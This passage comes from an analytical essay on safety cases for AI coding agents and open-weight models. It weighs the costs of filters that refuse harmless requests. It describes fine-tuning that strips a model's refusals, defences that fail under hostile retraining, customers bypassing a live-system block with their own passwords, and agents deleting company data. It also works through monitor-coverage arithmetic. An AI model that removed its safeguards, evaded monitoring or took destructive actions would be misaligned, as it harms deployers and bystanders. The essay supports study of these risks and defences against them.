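The rule allows all these methods, because a developer that verifies a control can count it in the safety case. But a developer that has verified the controls at fifty large companies can't assume that all other deployers have similar ones.

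### The burden on careful deployers

A software company with tested backups and an engineer on call may not want an agent that refuses to work on live systems because other customers are reckless. Such design choices have already hurt careful deployers. Fable 5's filters sometimes block harmless requests, and its data retention rule kept banks and law firms from using the model. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a model that refuses harmless requests to an overzealous censor.

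Whether a restriction is worth the burden depends partly on how much harm it prevents. Suppose that each year a restriction costs 1,000 customers $2,000 each, or $2 million in total, and prevents 30 incidents. If each incident costs $50,000, the restriction saves $1.5 million and isn't worth having. If each costs $500,000, it saves $15 million.

Who suffers the harm also matters. When a firm's agent deletes the firm's own files, the firm has taken a risk with its own property, and there is a fair argument for allowing that. The argument fails when the agent leaks customers' records or attacks another company's systems. Developers could let deployers waive protections that guard only the deployer, but not those that protect outsiders. The two are not always easy to separate, since an insurer that loses its own files may also lose the record of a customer's unpaid claim.

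The rule requires a developer to estimate harm across the deployers it actually serves, not to design for the worst deployer imaginable. The worst of its actual deployers matter in proportion to the danger they create. The cost objection still holds in one respect, which is that proving a deployer is careful is expensive. A company with a compliance department can produce an audit quickly, while a two-person firm that is just as careful may have no evidence to offer.

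### Testing without the deployer's controls

The simplest reform is to begin every safety case with the deletion test and publish the resulting estimate of harm as a baseline.

The best-documented attempt is OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI staff imitated an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained separate versions in biology and hacking.

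For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on expert material, including laboratory protocols with errors inserted by another model. It improved substantially on many tests. OpenAI had already judged its o3 model to be below its "High" threshold. The trained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biological tests and lower on the other three. It did about as well as o3 on tests from the nonprofit SecureBio.

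Training the model in hacking barely helped. After practising on 264 challenges, it still scored below o3 and solved none of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. Someone searching published code for flaws in private might accept that many attempts, but the number would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

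These results were among the reasons OpenAI gave for releasing the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the true danger might be higher, because their training sets were small, their software tools were basic, and an attacker could put back hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned a year earlier that developers have little incentive to search for misuse they can't fix, because they would then have to admit that they were knowingly releasing a dangerous model. They recommended that outsiders lead such tests. SecureBio's involvement only partly addressed that concern, since OpenAI did the malicious training itself.

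The test will also become outdated, because attackers' methods will keep improving and OpenAI can't withdraw the weights. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by how much it adds to what is already available. If each of five releases is three points more dangerous than the last, no single step looks alarming, but the total increase is fifteen points.

### Worst-case testing since gpt-oss

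Other developers have been slow to follow. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported trying to retrain it for harm before release. Tse and colleagues now call such tests necessary, in a framework that the developer Z.AI helped to write. The framework describes how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an API, and only then as weights. It gives no results from any attempt to make that model dangerous.

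Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accompanied the release of two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company says it tests its models robustly and also asks whether the surrounding "ecosystem" is ready, meaning that defenders have had time to prepare. It proposes choosing the most open form of release the evidence supports.

Researchers don't yet agree on how to run a worst-case test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing methods, reports that teams use different attacks and measures. Developers of defences often report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands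 of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Removing hazardous material before training seems to be a longer-lasting defence, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has less to recover. Casper and colleagues report that one such filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. But the filtered model still answered dangerous questions when someone supplied a textbook, and OpenAI found no clear benefit from the milder filtering it tried on gpt-oss. Filtering may also be a poor way to prevent hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

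A baseline test protects people only while its result is favourable. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber security. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A safety case for such a model has to rely on controls. Open-weight models trail the leading models by several months according to the Singapore document, or by about a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that lag holds, someone may be able to release weights with similar abilities during 2027.

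A developer following the rule strictly would withhold the model's weights. Researchers would then lose the chance to inspect the model, hospitals the option of running it on their own premises, and small countries some independence from a few foreign companies. Tse and colleagues list all three as benefits of openness, and they are substantial.

Developers should test for careless deployers differently from malicious ones. For an ordinary agent, the baseline test should involve no attacker. The developer would give the agent broad permissions, vague instructions and some impossible tasks, switch off the prompts and monitors, and count how often it did damage in a sealed copy of a working company. This ought to cost less than retraining a model to help make weapons, and it addresses the harm most customers are likely to encounter.

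### Moving controls to the developer

When a baseline is too high, a developer can run more of the controls itself or turn them on by default. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this general approach, including safeguards that block some outputs and monitoring of models in external use. Auto mode's results suggest that defaults can work well.

These controls work whether or not the customer is careful, so the safety case should rely mostly on them. But they require the developer to see more of its customers' work, and they make customers depend on the developer's judgement and continued goodwill. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June after the government's order, customers with excellent controls of their own lost it along with everyone else. A handful of companies would have considerable power if every business needed their permission for each risky action.

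A developer can limit the loss of privacy by collecting settings instead of content. To calculate coverage, it needs to know whether a monitor is on and what the agent is allowed to access, but it doesn't need to read the customer's contracts. Measuring how well the monitor detects harm does require examples, which could come from planted tests.

A hosted model can still lose its safeguards, because some developers let customers retrain it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which retraining removed safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tse and colleagues add that this can happen by accident, since retraining on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals. An insurer that retrains a model on old claims to improve its service could therefore weaken the model's safeguards. The developer should test each retrained version or leave it out of the safety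 case.

Defaults can help a little even with open weights. A developer can ship the model with a filter that checks requests and answers. Anyone can delete the filter, so it won't stop a determined criminal, but Tse and colleagues expect it to prevent some accidental misuse. The developer would still need evidence before counting that benefit in the safety case.

### More powers in exchange for evidence

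Tiered access usually depends on who the customer is and what they intend. A developer could also make an agent's powers depend on how the customer supervises it. Every customer would get an agent that can read code and propose changes, but before the agent could change live systems, the customer would have to prove that they have a restricted account, a working backup and a person who answers alerts.

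Feakins and colleagues argue that the more capable and opaque an AI system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. This is a reason to look at the organisation as well as the model. They disagree with a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for weak AI systems.

A developer should ask deployers to demonstrate their practices, for example by restoring a backup or replying promptly to an unannounced test alert. If it asked for documents instead, it would collect many copied templates, like those English hospitals could use to meet a legal duty. Each test shows only how one team behaved on one day, so the developer has to repeat it.

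Such a scheme would favour large companies, as licensing schemes often do. It would also give developers a detailed picture of their customers' weaknesses, which competitors and thieves would like to have. Independent assessors could hold the evidence and send the developer only a pass or a fail, but customers would then have to trust and pay the assessors. No published trial shows how many incidents the scheme would prevent. The main argument for it is that a developer can refuse a request for more power much more easily than it can withdraw power from a paying customer.

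### Thresholds that void the case

Feakins and colleagues recall that safety engineers have long complained about "safety case shelf-ware", documents that nobody consults once the system is in use. Customers' habits can change within months, so a safety case for an AI agent needs conditions under which it lapses.

Some triggers for revisiting a safety case already exist. Buhl and colleagues' sketch expires when improvements exceed its allowance, and Anthropic listed events that would undermine the main claims its case depends on. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, design, tools or method of release. Apart from a few of Anthropic's events, these triggers are all changes on the developer's side. A case that relies on deployers also needs triggers based on their behaviour, such as the share of dangerous use that occurs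 with the monitor on.

Waiting for incidents would be too slow a way to detect a problem. Suppose the developer's limit is 10 serious incidents a year, or 2.5 a quarter on average, and it raises the alarm after six in one quarter. If the true rate is at the limit, this gives a false alarm in about 4 per cent of quarters. But if the true rate doubles to 20 a year, the alarm goes off in only 38 per cent of quarters. Customers may also hide incidents. A fall in coverage shows up sooner because coverage can be measured every day.

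A threshold is useful only if crossing it has a consequence. The developer should commit in advance to reducing the agent's powers, or publishing a new case, within a fixed number of days. Customers will dislike this, because a firm that has built its work around an agent could lose some of the agent's powers through other firms' carelessness. Reducing powers only where the control is missing would be fairer, if the developer can identify those deployments.

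A developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. Casper and colleagues contrast gpt-oss, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 by restoring the old version for everyone. If new evidence voids the safety case for an open-weight model, the only remaining options are to warn people, ask websites to stop hosting it and help potential victims protect themselves.

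### Preparing society for failures

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore favour many kinds of defence in addition to aligning the model, and call resilience the most neglected. They were announcing a research organisation that will study resilience, among other things, so they have a stake in resilience being seen as important, but their argument doesn't depend on that.

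Preparedness reduces the damage after other controls have failed, or gives attackers fewer openings. Email scanners catch phishing whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies that synthesise DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. A firm with a tested backup can recover in an hour after an agent deletes its database, a loss that could otherwise put it out of business. These measures work against open-weight models and unsanctioned agents, which no developer can supervise, and they don't require anyone to read private conversations or restrict access to AI.

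People who didn't choose the risk have to pay for such defences. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in 2024 that the cost to society is great, and that the law has no tool for making developers bear their share. The benefits also arrive slowly, because thousands of organisations have to act.

Tse and colleagues include a society's resilience in their risk threshold, so a model could be safe enough to release in a well-prepared society but too dangerous in another. This is reasonable in principle, but a safety case that does this could end up assuming a careful society instead of a careful deployer. A developer that counts on DNA suppliers to check their orders needs to know how many do. People in other countries can also download open weights, so the safety case should consider the least prepared society with access to the model as well as the developer's own.

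| Remedy | How it reduces or exposes the risk | Evidence so far | Main price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without deployer-run controls | Shows whether the case needs deployers at all | One detailed public test of an open-weight model; methods unsettled | Less openness when the model fails |
| Developer-run controls and defaults | Protect customers who do nothing | Good for blocking dangerous commands; filters have sometimes been missing | Privacy, and more power for developers |
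| Powers in exchange for evidence | Keep dangerous abilities from unsupervised agents | Little direct evidence | Advantage to large firms; disclosure of weaknesses |
| Thresholds that void the case | Catch changes in deployers' behaviour | Used for models' abilities, hardly at all for deployers' habits | Some data collection; disruption for customers |
| Preparedness in society | Limits the damage when controls fail | Established for phishing and backups; thin for catastrophic risks | Public expense, borne partly by bystanders |

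The developer should start with the first remedy because it is mostly analysis, and the developer can use it to work out how much it needs from the others. Developer-run controls have the best evidence for closing the remaining gap. Preparedness takes the longest and is the main protection once weights are public.

### The coding agent rewritten

The developer of the hypothetical coding agent originally claimed about 5 serious incidents a year, but the estimate based on the monitor's measured coverage was 43, well above the limit of 10. The revision below uses more invented numbers.

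Without deployer-run controls, the baseline is 100 incidents a year. The developer finds that 70 of them involve changes to live systems and 30 do not. It makes two changes that apply to everyone:

- It moves the monitor to its own servers. There the monitor can't see the customer's network, so it stops only 80 per cent of harmful actions instead of 95. But logs show that it runs in at least 98 per cent of use, weighted by danger. It therefore lets through 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or 21.6 per cent, of the harm.
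- It blocks the agent from live systems by default. Some customers get around the block by handing the agent their own passwords, and the developer estimates from its logs that a tenth of the live-system danger remains.

This leaves 37 incidents (30 + 7) before monitoring and 8 after. Eight is within the limit without any help from customers, so the developer could stop there.

Many customers want live access, however, so the developer offers it to those who show that they have given the agent a restricted account that can't delete backups, restored a backup successfully in a test, and answered unannounced test alerts. These customers account for 28 of the 70 live-system incidents in the baseline. The monitor lets through about 6 of the 28, and audits support a claim that the restricted accounts and backups prevent at least three quarters of those, leaving 1.5. For all other customers, a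 tenth of the 42 live-system incidents remain, or 4.2. Adding the 30 incidents that don't involve live systems brings this to 34.2, of which the monitor lets through 7.4.

The new total is 8.9 incidents a year. The developer doesn't count people answering alerts as a separate safeguard, because they can't respond to an alert that the monitor never raised.

| Original claim | What happens to it | Revised form |
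|---|---|---|
| The agent would cause 100 incidents a year without controls | Survives | A baseline that the developer retests after each major change to the agent |
| The monitor stops 95 per cent of harmful actions | Survives only as a test result | The monitor on the developer's servers stops 80 per cent and runs in at least 98 per cent of weighted use |
| Customers install a monitor and answer its alerts (unstated) | Dropped for general use; answering alerts becomes a condition of live access | Qualifying customers pass unannounced tests |
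| The agent will cause about 5 incidents a year | Dropped | About 8.9, including customers with live access |
| The agent is acceptably safe for any customer | Dropped | Acceptably safe without live access on the developer's servers, and with live access for customers who meet the conditions |

The case also provides no support for releasing an open-weight version. Anyone who downloaded the weights could leave out both the server monitor and the block on live systems, which would bring the estimate back to 100 incidents or more. The case would not cover sales through a cloud reseller until the reseller supplied evidence that it ran the same monitor.

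The developer then calculates when the revised case would fail. If nothing else changes, the total exceeds the limit of 10 when the monitor's coverage falls below about 95 per cent, or when workarounds preserve more than 22 per cent of the live-system danger among customers who don't qualify. The developer might set early warnings at 96 and 15 per cent, but if coverage and workarounds reach those levels together, the total is already just over 10. It should therefore recalculate the whole estimate each month and void the case when the total exceeds the limit, even if neither measure has crossed its own threshold.

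The revised agent is less useful to some people who would have used it well. A careful two-person firm can't get live access if it has nobody to answer alerts at night, and every customer must let the developer's monitor read the agent's commands. The original agent had neither requirement, but given the measured coverage, it caused nearly five times as many serious incidents.
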